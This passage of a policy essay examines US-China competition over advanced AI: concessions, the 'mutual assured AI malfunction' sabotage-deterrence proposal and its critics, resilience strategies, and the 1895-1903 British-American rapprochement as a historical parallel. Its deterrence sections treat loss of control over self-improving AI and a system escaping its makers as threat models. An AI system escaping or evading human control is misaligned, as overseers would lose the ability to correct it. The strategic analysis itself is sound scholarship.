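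On rule-making, though, the United States is more reluctant than China, mostly for reasons that have little to do with China. The two governments have agreed on a safety channel and, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in November Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Because the Trump administration does not want global rules, it will not write them jointly with China.

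The largest concession would be for the United States to limit or pause its training of more capable models. Nobody who fears a Chinese lead would accept this unless China did the same, so it would require a treaty. Rendall and colleagues list several such proposals, including a worldwide moratorium and an international monopoly on advanced research, modelled on the failed plans of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. They doubt that states would accept the necessary inspections. They also expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which limits on large data centres would not prevent. Beijing might also object, because an equal cap at today's level would preserve the American lead.

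### What Beijing says it wants

*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi asked Trump at their Beijing summit in May 2026 whether their countries could "overcome the Thucydides Trap", the supposed tendency of rising and leading powers to go to war. It also records their agreement on a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained the phrase a day later in the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He said that cooperation should be the core of the relationship, competition should stay within limits, policy should stay consistent, and neither side should regard war as acceptable. He also said that each country should respect the other's political system, "core interests" and right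 to development.

Neither text mentions AI. When reporters raised the subject, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded mildly. He said the leaders had agreed to open a government dialogue on AI and that the two countries should work together to develop and govern it (The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). He also called for "openness and inclusiveness" in AI (quoted in The Express Tribune's *China says ready to work with all parties on energy security*).

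Chinese scholars have asked for less than that. In 2019 An considered cooperation on developing AI virtually impossible for the time being. He expected strategic competition to last for decades and wanted the two governments to control the risks and eventually settle into a balance of power. Chivvis and colleagues could accept most of this.

China's official position goes further than Chivvis and colleagues' offer on several points. On Taiwan, Wang called reunification a "historic mission" and asked for "concrete actions" from Washington, warning that mishandling the issue could lead to clashes and even conflict. Chivvis and colleagues want Washington to say more clearly that it does not support Taiwanese independence or seek to keep the island permanently separate from China. But they would help Taiwan defend itself, and they rule out trading the island for a general settlement.

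The two sides disagree less openly about technology. If China has a right to development that others must respect, Beijing can call any chip control a violation of that right, while Chivvis and colleagues ask it to accept those controls as normal. The two sides also differ over rank. In November Xi called for an "equality-based and orderly multipolar world" (Xinhua, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). The Carnegie scenario gives China something close to equality in East Asia and a larger role elsewhere, while the United States keeps its worldwide military advantage.

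The kind of peace Organski describes requires a satisfied challenger. This is a problem for a president who wants to accommodate China, because its largest demand, Taiwan, has nothing to do with AI. Meeting Beijing's requests on AI would take fairly small concessions, but there is no reason to think that chips or a role in making the rules would satisfy it over Taiwan.

### Would concessions invite more demands?

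Critics say that if China gets one concession, it will ask for another. Chivvis and colleagues accept this in the case of Taiwan, the issue that matters most to Beijing. They write that giving way there could embolden China's leaders to act more aggressively elsewhere.

A concession can invite further demands because the rival learns that pressure works, or because the concession makes the rival stronger. Most arguments about Munich concern the first effect, but in AI the second may matter more. A seat on a standards body adds little to China's power, but a shipment of advanced chips adds some even if Beijing draws no conclusion about American resolve, and a China with more compute can demand more. This is a reason to prefer shared rules to chip sales. If compute matters as much as Anthropic thinks, it also reverses the order given above, because chip sales would give up more than shared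 rules.

The usual reply is that refusing every concession also affects a rival's behavior, because the rival learns that restraint brings no reward. Chivvis and colleagues argue that an adversary has to know it will gain something by holding back. Washington fears that its restraint would embolden Beijing, and Beijing fears that its own restraint encourages Washington to back Taiwanese independence. If neither rewards the other's restraint, both have good reason to abandon it.

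Both sides of this argument can cite détente. Washington treated the Soviet Union as an equal, signed arms control treaties and sold it grain, but Soviet troops still invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Chivvis and colleagues reply that détente reduced the danger of war through the 1970s and prepared the way for the peaceful end of the Cold War. They may be right on both points, but the Soviet Union expanded in places détente did not cover while still receiving its benefits. An AI agreement would not cover Taiwan or the South China Sea.

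The record since January 2026 is mildly encouraging. Each government relaxed some of its controls, and Beijing held back when Washington tightened again in November. Xi pressed his claim to Taiwan during the thaw, but China has made that demand for decades, so the easing did not provoke it. Both governments traded concessions they could withdraw within weeks, which limited what either could lose by misjudging the other. Accepting Chinese parity in frontier AI would be much harder to reverse.

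## The case for mutual deterrence

A third group thinks peace depends less on who is ahead than on whether each power can wreck the other's most ambitious AI projects. If China and the United States both can, neither can turn a lead into dominance, and Washington would not need a permanent lead or a settlement with Beijing.

The main statement of this view is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote in early 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have led to its own destruction.

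### How the threat would work

Suppose one country is close to building superintelligence and its rivals are not. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it could treat its rivals as the conquistadors treated the Aztecs. The rivals have reason to stop the project either way, and promises from the leader would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They regard sabotage as self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance.

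They most want to deter fully automated recursive self-improvement, which they call an intelligence recursion. Chinese and American models may be only months apart now, but a recursion could turn that into a huge gap in capability. The country running it would also be supervising very little of the work, so it would be most likely to lose control then.

A worried government would escalate its sabotage in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps would give the other side a chance to back down.

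Deterrence is one part of a three-part strategy. The second part, nonproliferation, means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The third, competitiveness, means using AI to strengthen the American economy and armed forces so that the United States does not fall behind. The United States could follow all three parts and still compete hard with China, as long as neither country sought a monopoly on superintelligence.

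MAIM can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is building, sabotage works, and any fighting stays limited. Hendrycks and Khoja think the first two conditions hold today. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to put underground easily, most labs have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Protecting a project against these threats would slow it down. To keep any fighting limited, they want governments to discuss red lines, agree on steps of escalation, allow inspections and avoid fortifying their projects in ways that would alarm a rival.

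Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted the American government to lock down the labs. Even within *Superintelligence Strategy*, the advice against fortification is hard to reconcile with nonproliferation, which requires labs to guard their models. The two are compatible only if security is strong enough to stop criminals but weak enough to let in a major intelligence service, and that balance would be hard to achieve.

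### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable. They think MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A missile launch is unmistakable | Progress is gradual, so no single step stands out |
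| Warning | Governments can see missiles coming | Developers might hide or scatter a project, and outsiders might misjudge its abilities |
| A known attacker | The source of a missile is plain | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Enough would survive to hit back | Nobody knows what an attack by advanced AI could destroy |
| A response that works | The enemy cannot intercept it | Developers can rebuild data centres or train elsewhere |
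| Weapons that stay under control | Warheads do nothing by themselves | An AI system might escape its makers |
| Shared understanding | Each side knows all of the above | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project is finished, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and the victim does not need to know who did the damage, because the risk of sabotage deters anyway. MAIM also has to last only some years, until governments can replace it with something they can verify.

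This answers the point about surviving forces better than the one about attribution. The early steps of escalation are meant to send a message, and a government that cannot tell who ruined its training run does not know whose objections to consider. It might also blame the wrong country. Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason for sabotage than China, since Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

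*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the difference between nuclear weapons and AI into a formula. Let V be what a state would gain from a successful first strike, π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage the state suffers if it does not, and I the cost of making the attempt. The state is just willing to strike when

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, for example, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 102. If the enemy can almost certainly retaliate, so that the chance of success, π, is 1 in 100, the prize must be worth at least 10,000. Secure retaliation therefore makes waiting the better choice for both sides.

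The loser of an AI race has no similar protection. A country that builds superintelligence and controls it would dominate everyone who might retaliate, and if it loses control, the countries that held back suffer too. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to deter such bids for dominance through the threat of sabotage. The formula suggests this may not be enough, because sabotage lowers the chance that a bid succeeds, but a bidder that fails loses only its project. If D, the loss from failure, is 1 instead of 100, the prize needed to justify a bid at odds of 1 in 100 drops from 10,000 to 199, and people who believe in superintelligence think the prize is enormous.

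Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made the same objection without the algebra in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They work at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. They argued that a country that halts its own programme for fear of sabotage loses about as much as one whose rival wrecks it, so it might as well carry on.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a country that raced anyway. It would push that country towards less dangerous methods than a recursion, and defending the project would use up money and effort. A government that ignored warnings, refused to negotiate and fortified its data centres would also reveal its intentions, and others could then consider "sober next steps". They do not say what these steps are, but war is the main one left against a government that carries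 on despite sabotage.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The RAND critics thought the threat was not credible. AI depends on hundreds of sites, and neither country could hit that many in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Both sides would also have to decide when to act based on poor intelligence, with no obvious threshold. Mazarr later quoted their prediction of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other's laboratories with near paranoia.

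In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and both sides of this dispute cite American warnings of this kind. Hendrycks and Khoja use them to argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line, since no rival has taken down the US power grid. Wildeford and Delaney use the 2018 policy to argue that China would risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American AI project, and might prefer to take its chances with American superintelligence. Both readings are reasonable, but the first supports the second. If a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it probably protects data centres too, which weakens the case for MAIM because MAIM depends on a credible threat to sabotage them.

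There is also a historical reason for doubt. Hendrycks and Schmidt recall in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years. During that time the Soviet Union stole secrets and built its own bomb rather than attack the American programme. China might do the same with AI if it expected to catch up quickly, particularly if it could steal the models. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a recursion would leave enough time for that.

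Governments would also have to believe in the danger. Most countries regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on a sudden AI breakthrough. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This suggests that leaders who believed in the danger would act on it, though it does not show that they will come to believe in it.

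David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a more sympathetic critic. He agrees that states will not accept unrestricted AI development by their rivals. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens losses elsewhere even if the project succeeds. Denial is usually more stable, but he thinks sabotage can only delay AI, because developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version and hardware is spread over many sites with different owners. In the war games he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace. He admits this is a small sample, but if it is representative, a country that wanted to stop its rival would have to move from denial to punishment, with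 a much higher risk of war.

Abecassis also doubts that a ban on recursion would give enough warning, because it would forbid the last step before superintelligence, while ordinary progress in programming already brings AI closer to doing research by itself. Models can also become much more capable after training, in ways their developers do not foresee. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably need months or years to produce superintelligence, and that inspections would let governments set earlier limits. Abecassis considers this circular, since governments need inspections to make the threat convincing but cannot obtain them without a convincing threat.

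The argument about gradual progress has become stronger since 2025. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may already be under way, because AI coding agents now do much of the engineering for new models. They also describe current measurements of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong. If so, a government accused of starting a recursion can answer that people are still involved, and its accusers will struggle to prove otherwise.

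Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because inspectors can monitor factories and buildings more easily than the use of software. The drawback is that neither country would develop advanced AI for the time being, so deterrence would serve to enforce a halt. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had called in 2023 for an international moratorium that signatories would enforce, if necessary, by airstrike.

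Delaney later reviewed the debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and put the chance that MAIM will slow American AI by six months or more at about 25%. He multiplied three estimates: a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that it will then resort to sabotage, and a 60% chance that Washington will back down. This method may understate the effect of a threat, because the second step counts only delays caused by sabotage, and a fully effective threat could slow American AI without any.

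Delaney treats whether MAIM would be desirable as a separate question. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to solve the alignment problem without a slowdown, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one run by the United States. Someone who favours MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and security loose enough for China to see in. Those who prefer an American race to superintelligence should want fortified sites and a public promise of severe retaliation.

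### Riding out the race

Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives that rely on resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think the greatest danger comes from an all-out race, which countries join because they believe the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to prepare to get through the transition to AGI without disaster, whatever course it takes, by making the American AI industry and its infrastructure harder to disrupt and by developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they change. In Cold War strategy, riding out an attack meant absorbing it with enough forces left to retaliate.

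They do not aim to win the race or to slow it down. Supporters of the American lead would find it hard to give up the first aim, and advocates of MAIM the second. The proposal does address the fear of decline that Copeland describes, because a country that can survive being second has less reason to attack the leader in desperation. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), another RAND paper, also puts resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy, as a way to compete over the long term.

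In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that resilience might keep the peace better than threats. He thinks Hendrycks and his co-authors get MAD backwards, because nuclear deterrence was stable when neither superpower could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make striking first a policy. He recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and fortify its AI infrastructure, keep up with China's progress, and exchange pledges with Beijing not to attack each other's projects.

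A bunker for AI chips would therefore make Mazarr feel safer and Hendrycks more worried. A missile silo protects a weapon that a government keeps mainly to retaliate, but a fortified data centre protects a country's ability to leave its rival behind as well as its ability to keep up. Wildeford and Delaney describe fortification, secrecy and threats of massive retaliation as a way for Washington to preserve the option of decisive victory. Beijing would have trouble telling that policy from Mazarr's unless the United States also accepted that China would fortify its own sites.

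Mazarr is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to change factories and armies. In that case, no country would gain world dominance in a single moment, and sabotage would have little to prevent. He concedes that a sudden threshold could change this. If one country pulled far ahead, resilience would keep the other's data centres running but would not restore the balance of power. Frelinger and Mueller's plan to counter the rival's new weapons would then matter more but also be much harder to carry out.

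### Accepting equality, refusing supremacy

This kind of deterrence is partly accommodation, because an American government that accepted MAIM would let China catch up in AI and give Beijing something close to a veto over any attempt to pull decisively ahead. That is a larger concession than any sale of chips. Wildeford and Delaney point out that it would freeze the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic, which American leaders may refuse to do. Some would also call it giving in to blackmail. Delaney suggests that a president could avoid that charge by presenting a slowdown as a response to safety concerns.

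But MAIM falls well short of accommodation as T. V. Paul defines it. The two governments would remain hostile, and China would gain no new standing and no concessions on Taiwan. China also might not reach equality, since Washington could keep its export controls and a modest lead. Beijing would get some protection against domination, and the United States would have the same protection if China ever moved ahead.

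Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat will lead to negotiated limits on AI. They argue that wary governments will not accept limits unless they can detect and stop cheating, and that deterrence gives them the means to do so and a reason to negotiate. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and reports some support for this. According to one of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable.

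By then, however, Moscow had an arsenal and no longer needed to overtake anyone to be safe. Abecassis doubts that either government is satisfied enough with its position in AI to accept a similar settlement. China wants to match or surpass American technology, and many Americans want to use AI to defend Western values against a rising China. Delaney thinks that even an established MAIM regime would depend on verification, because without it each government would be tempted to secretly break out first.

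## How Britain made room for the United States, 1895 to 1903

Britain and the United States stopped preparing to fight each other around 1900, and did so without inspections or threats of sabotage. In December 1895 President Grover Cleveland all but threatened Britain with war over a border in South America. By 1903 Theodore Roosevelt was comparing a war with Britain to a civil war. Between those years, British governments gave way to the United States on a series of issues, nearly all in the Americas.

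People who hope for a similar transition between the United States and China have few other cases to point to. Charles Kupchan, a political scientist at Georgetown University, calls the British-American case "the only case of peaceful transition on record" in the opening chapter of his book on how rivalries end (the Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt*). Kori Schake, then deputy head of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, said in the Henry Jackson Society's *Safe Passage* (2018) talk that she had planned to compare five peaceful transitions but found only one.

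In 1895 Britain and the United States seemed unlikely to become friends. They had gone to war in 1775 and 1812. In 1845, by Schake's account, President James Polk tried to end their joint rule over Oregon, and he backed down only when Britain began marching soldiers west and gathering a fleet to bombard American cities. Americans defined themselves against Britain, and the British upper classes saw corruption and mob rule in American democracy.

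### Venezuela, 1895 to 1899

The disputed border lay between Venezuela and British Guiana, now Guyana. Around 1840 Robert Schomburgk, a surveyor working for the British government, drew a line that extended the colony to the mouth of the Orinoco River. Venezuela claimed everything west of the Essequibo River, which was more than half the colony. Neither government pressed its claim for years, until miners found gold.

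Venezuela broke off relations with Britain in 1887 over a border dispute and kept appealing to Washington under the Monroe Doctrine, the American declaration of 1823 against new European colonies in the Americas. It had little success until it hired a lobbyist, William Scruggs, a former American envoy whom Washington had dismissed for bribing Venezuela's president. Scruggs published a pamphlet about British aggression, and early in 1895 Congress unanimously recommended arbitration, in which a panel of judges would settle the border.

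That July the secretary of state, Richard Olney, sent London a 12,000-word note declaring the United States "practically sovereign on this continent". Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, replied four months later that the Monroe Doctrine did not apply. On 17 December Cleveland asked Congress to pay for a commission to find the true border. He said that if Britain then tried to rule land on the wrong side of it, the United States would have a duty to resist "by every means in its power". Congress voted the money the next day.

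In January 1896 the British cabinet gave way. Kupchan and Schake disagree about why. In his Carnegie Council talk *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), Kupchan says the Admiralty told ministers it did not have the ships for a war with the United States. Schake says there is "no question" that the United States would have lost. Both can be right. The Royal Navy was much larger than the American navy, but it also had to watch France and Russia, which had become allies in 1894, and ships sent to the Caribbean could not do that. Also, on 3 January the German emperor had publicly congratulated the Boers, the Dutch-descended settlers of South Africa, on defeating a raid from British territory, and British newspapers began to treat him as a worse enemy than President Cleveland.

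Britain conceded that the United States had a right to intervene in the dispute, and it stopped insisting that land inside Schomburgk's line be excluded from arbitration. It then bargained hard over the terms and won a rule that fifty years' occupation gave good title to land. The tribunal had two US Supreme Court justices, two British judges and a Russian chairman, but no Venezuelan. In October 1899 it awarded Britain about 90% of the disputed territory.

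Venezuela lost the most, although Washington had set out to protect it. The Americans negotiated without consulting Venezuela, whose president spoke of national humiliation. Britain recognised American primacy in the region and kept nearly all the disputed land. Venezuela later revived its claim to that land and held a referendum on it in 2023.

### A failed treaty and a useful war

With the Venezuelan dispute headed for arbitration, Olney and the British ambassador, Julian Pauncefote, signed a treaty in January 1897 that would have sent all major future disputes between their two countries to arbitration as well. Cleveland, his successor William McKinley and most leading newspapers supported it. Irish-Americans, who hated British rule in Ireland, fought it. The Senate exempted the most important subjects and required its own two-thirds vote before any other dispute could go to arbitration.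 In May it rejected the weakened treaty by a vote of 43 to 26 in favour, three short of the two-thirds needed.

Britain had offered to put even its most important disputes before judges and got nothing, yet relations kept improving. Kupchan (2010), in *From International Anarchy to International Society*, describes rapprochement as resting on "tacit understandings to preserve peace", where closer communities of states have written rules. This is a good example, but a less reassuring one for AI. An unwritten understanding was fairly safe then because each government could see whether the other was moving troops to a border or ships to a port, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing can see what AI models the other is training.

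The next year the United States went to war with Spain over Cuba. Salisbury's government had no particular reason to help. Conservatives disliked colonial revolts, and Britain had long preferred a Spanish Cuba because Spanish rule kept trade in the Caribbean stable. But the government secretly asked McKinley whether he minded before it joined other European governments in urging peace. It hurried through the sale of two cruisers to the US Navy, sold it coal, and let American forces use British undersea telegraph cables. Arthur Balfour, who was running the Foreign Office while Salisbury was away, ordered strict non-interference.

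Britain ruled the seas, so its refusal to interfere mattered a great deal. Schake cites the memoirs of the American commander at Manila Bay, who wrote that he could not have succeeded without the British. His ships had sailed from Hong Kong, where British soldiers and sailors cheered them off. Britain's favour to the United States harmed Spain, which lost most of what remained of its empire, and the Filipinos, who got a new colonial ruler instead of independence.

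Washington began to return the favours. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, previously unfriendly to Britain, introduced a measure to pay it an arbitration award that the United States had withheld for years. When Britain went to war with the Boers in 1899, the US government refused to support the Boers, although much of the American public sympathised with them. Kupchan sees this exchange as the second of four phases by which enemies become friends. A state with too many enemies makes a concession, the other side reciprocates, their societies mix, and finally people on both sides start describing each other as kin.

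### The canal

The canal was the first issue on which Britain gave up something of its own. Under an 1850 treaty, neither country could have exclusive control over a canal across Central America. Americans had come to resent the treaty, especially after 1898, when the battleship *Oregon* took more than two months to sail around South America from the Pacific coast to the war in the Caribbean.

In 1900 John Hay, the secretary of state, agreed with Julian Pauncefote, the British ambassador, that the United States could build a canal on its own but could not fortify it. The Senate rewrote the agreement, and Britain refused the changes. In November 1901 the two men signed a second treaty that dropped the ban on fortifications. Britain kept only a promise that ships of all nations could use the canal on equal terms.

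Britain had given up a veto over the canal that it had held for half a century. Once the canal opened, the US Navy could move ships between the Atlantic and the Pacific in a few weeks, and in a war Britain would have little chance of controlling the Caribbean. Canadian ministers had wanted London to hold back on the canal until the Americans compromised over the Alaskan border. But London, with an army tied down in South Africa, dealt with the two questions separately, and Canada lost its best bargaining counter.

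### The blockade

Britain still acted as a great power in the Americas in December 1902, when it joined Germany and Italy in a naval blockade of Venezuela, whose new ruler, Cipriano Castro, had stopped paying foreign debts. The British asked Washington first, and it replied that it had no objection as long as nobody took territory. Roosevelt had said the year before that if a South American country misbehaved towards a European one, "let the European country spank it".

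Britain sent eight ships and Germany four, and together they shelled the forts at Puerto Cabello. American opinion turned against the operation, and the British press was disgusted to find itself on the same side as the Germans. The *Daily Mail* complained that Britain now had to follow Germany into "any wild enterprise". Castro offered arbitration, and Washington passed the offer on. London was more willing than Berlin to accept it. Under the settlement of February 1903, Venezuela pledged 30% of its customs duties to its creditors, and the court in The Hague later ruled that the blockading powers should be paid first.

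Venezuela paid Britain, but the court's ruling worried Washington because it rewarded creditors who had sent warships. Roosevelt soon announced that the United States would itself make sure small Caribbean states met their obligations, so that Europeans would have no excuse to intervene. Britain accepted this policy too.

By 1902 Americans were already judging the same behaviour differently depending on which country was responsible. The British had sent twice as many ships as the Germans, but Americans were mainly suspicious of the Germans. Roosevelt later boasted that he had frightened Germany off by threatening war, though he had not alerted the Senate or the Navy Department at the time.

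### Alaska

The last dispute was over the strip of coast that runs down from Alaska beside British Columbia. The Anglo-Russian treaty of 1825 put the border along the tops of mountains "parallel to the coast", but the mountains turned out not to run parallel to the coast or form a continuous range. The United States took over the Russian claim when it bought Alaska in 1867. It turned down a Canadian request for a survey as too expensive, since hardly anyone lived there.

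In 1897 prospectors rushed to the Klondike goldfields in Canada's Yukon, most of them through American-held ports. Canada wanted a harbour of its own, but it refused when McKinley offered it a permanent lease on one.

In 1903 Britain and the United States referred the Alaska boundary dispute to a tribunal of six. Roosevelt appointed his secretary of war, Elihu Root, along with Senator Henry Cabot Lodge and a former senator from Washington state. The British members were two Canadians and the Lord Chief Justice of England, Lord Alverstone. Roosevelt let London know that he would draw the line himself if the tribunal deadlocked. Alverstone voted with the Americans on most points, and on a group of four islands he supported a split that neither side's reading of the treaty could justify. Canada got no harbour, and the two Canadian members refused to sign the decision.

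Even the Canadian historian Hugh Keenleyside thought the Americans had the better legal case and that an impartial court would probably have reached much the same result. But Canadians were angry that Britain had used its vote to win American goodwill, and they blamed London more than Washington. Prime Minister Wilfrid Laurier told Parliament that Canada could not defend its rights while it remained a dependency, and the episode strengthened the demand for a separate Canadian foreign policy.

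Britain had now settled the last dispute likely to cause a war. It was already drawing up fewer plans to fight the United States and bringing warships home from the western Atlantic. Kupchan told the Carnegie Council that the cabinet kept quiet about the ships because it expected Parliament to be furious. The last British regulars left Canada in 1906.

### Why Britain gave way

The case is hard to learn from because nearly everything that might make two countries friendly was present. Bradford Perkins, whose 1968 book *The Great Rapprochement* probably gave the period its name, listed as causes America's new taste for empire, Britain's need to concentrate on Africa and the German navy, and the growing ties between American industry and the City of London. Others put more weight on geography, race or democracy.

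Other threats seem to explain the timing best. Britain had too many enemies and, from 1899, was fighting a war in South Africa that went badly. Kupchan finds that most of his 20 cases began with a state in this kind of trouble. The strongest evidence is that Britain also allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. The British did not think of any of these countries as family, and Russia was the most autocratic great power in Europe, so kinship probably does not explain why Britain made terms with the other powers but not with Germany.

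Threats do not explain why Britain placated the United States but resisted Germany, since both were growing fast. Geography helps explain the difference, because the United States wanted things thousands of miles from London, while Germany was building a battle fleet just across the North Sea. The political scientist Stephen Rock, who studied relations among Britain, the United States, Germany and France, contends in *Why Peace Breaks Out* (1989) that the balance of power does not by itself decide whether hostile countries make peace. He expects reconciliation to come more easily between states with complementary interests, such as a naval power and a land power. That example fits Britain and the United States better in 1895 than in 1903, by which time the United States was building a serious navy.

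Canada's vulnerability mattered too. It had about 5 million people and thousands of miles of open border with a country of 76 million, and Britain could not have afforded an army large enough to hold it. Any war with the United States would have begun with Britain losing its largest possession. The United States was exposed too, because the Royal Navy could still shell New York, a threat that had frightened President Polk in 1845. By the 1890s, though, Britain needed its ships elsewhere.

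The effect of trade and finance is harder to judge. Business people on both sides of the Atlantic wanted calm after Cleveland's message. British investors also had a large stake in the American election of 1896, because the Democratic candidate, William Jennings Bryan, wanted to coin silver freely, which would have reduced the value of the debts Americans owed them. Bryan accused Britain of dictating American policy. McKinley beat him, and in 1900 the United States formally joined Britain on the gold standard, which removed a source of hostility.

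Kupchan thinks trade had little to do with the rapprochement. In several of his cases, commerce between two countries shrank while their relations improved, and he concludes that diplomacy comes first and trade follows. The Anglo-German case supports him, since the two countries traded heavily right up to 1914. Rock argues that economies fit together best when they differ, as when one sells raw materials and the other sells manufactured goods. But the United States had been growing more like Britain since the Civil War, and by the 1890s it was a leading industrial competitor. Kupchan thinks peace requires societies organised along similar lines, so for him this growing similarity was a reason for friendship.

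Schake attributes the outcome mainly to what she calls sameness. Britain had extended the vote, the United States had begun to think of itself in imperial terms, and each came to see the other as more like itself than like anyone else. She points to an open letter in which about 350 members of the British Parliament called for arbitration of any dispute with the United States. Kupchan goes further, arguing that lasting peace requires a common culture, by which he means ethnicity, race and religion.

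Some of this culture was racist. Writers who appealed to "Anglo-Saxon" kinship told readers in both countries that their race was fit to rule others, a convenient message just as the United States was acquiring colonies. This idea of kinship left out many Americans, including the Irish Americans who had helped defeat the arbitration treaty.

Stacie Goddard, reviewing Kupchan's book in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4* (Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues, 2012), argued that his own account of the British case is about geopolitics. In her view, Britain gave up the Western Hemisphere because it could not hold it, and talk of Anglo-Saxon brotherhood may only have helped to persuade the public to accept the retreat. The order of events supports her argument. The cabinet made its first concession in 1896, but by Kupchan's own account ministers drew the public in only after 1898, when new transatlantic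 societies appeared and American newspaper writers began calling Britain a cousin. The two peoples had also shared a language and a religion throughout a century of hostility.

Kupchan's best evidence that culture mattered is Britain's alliance with Japan, which had similar strategic motives but collapsed by 1923. He blames racial distance. Goddard suggests that Britain may simply have dropped Japan to please the Americans. If so, the rapprochement with the United States helped end the alliance with Japan, and the two cases are not independent. Culture probably did less to start the rapprochement than to keep it going, for example by making a British warship off Venezuela look less alarming to Americans than a German one.

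Democracy both hindered and helped the accommodation. Voters and legislators did much to cause the trouble. Congress urged Cleveland on in 1895, Irish-American votes may have influenced him, and the Senate defeated one agreement and forced Britain to accept worse terms in another. Kupchan concludes that a government must be able to restrain its use of power abroad but need not be democratic. His examples include the Argentine and Brazilian juntas, which began to make peace in 1979. An elected government does have the advantage that outsiders can follow its debates in the newspapers, so Britain could tell fairly easily that hardly anyone in Washington wanted to invade it.

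Another reviewer, Seva Gunitsky, pointed out that Kupchan studies peace processes that succeeded and others that broke down, but not concessions that a rival took as weakness and answered with an attack. Nobody knows how many of those there were, and more detail about Britain cannot fill that gap. Gunitsky also noted that, in Kupchan's account, a state must be in serious trouble to concede, yet strong enough that conceding does not look like surrender. Britain met both conditions in 1896, when it had the largest navy in the world but too many places to send it.

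### What Britain kept

Britain's power rested on keeping a stronger fleet near home than any likely enemy could bring there, and on London's place at the centre of world trade and finance. It kept both between 1895 and 1903. The rights it gave up were all in one region: a say in other countries' borders, a veto over an unbuilt canal, a Canadian claim to a harbour, and the practice of sending gunboats to the Caribbean without considering Washington's reaction. In 1900 the Royal Navy still had about three times the tonnage of the American fleet.

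The retreat even strengthened Britain where it mattered most, because ships no longer needed off the American coast could be used in the North Sea, where the German fleet was growing. It is much easier for a leading power to give up a distant position and get back the forces it kept there than to hand over part of its strength.

The canal is the exception, because it added to American naval power and no British government could reverse the concession. But it added that power in the Caribbean and the Pacific, and being able to reach San Francisco quickly did not make the US Navy more dangerous in the English Channel.

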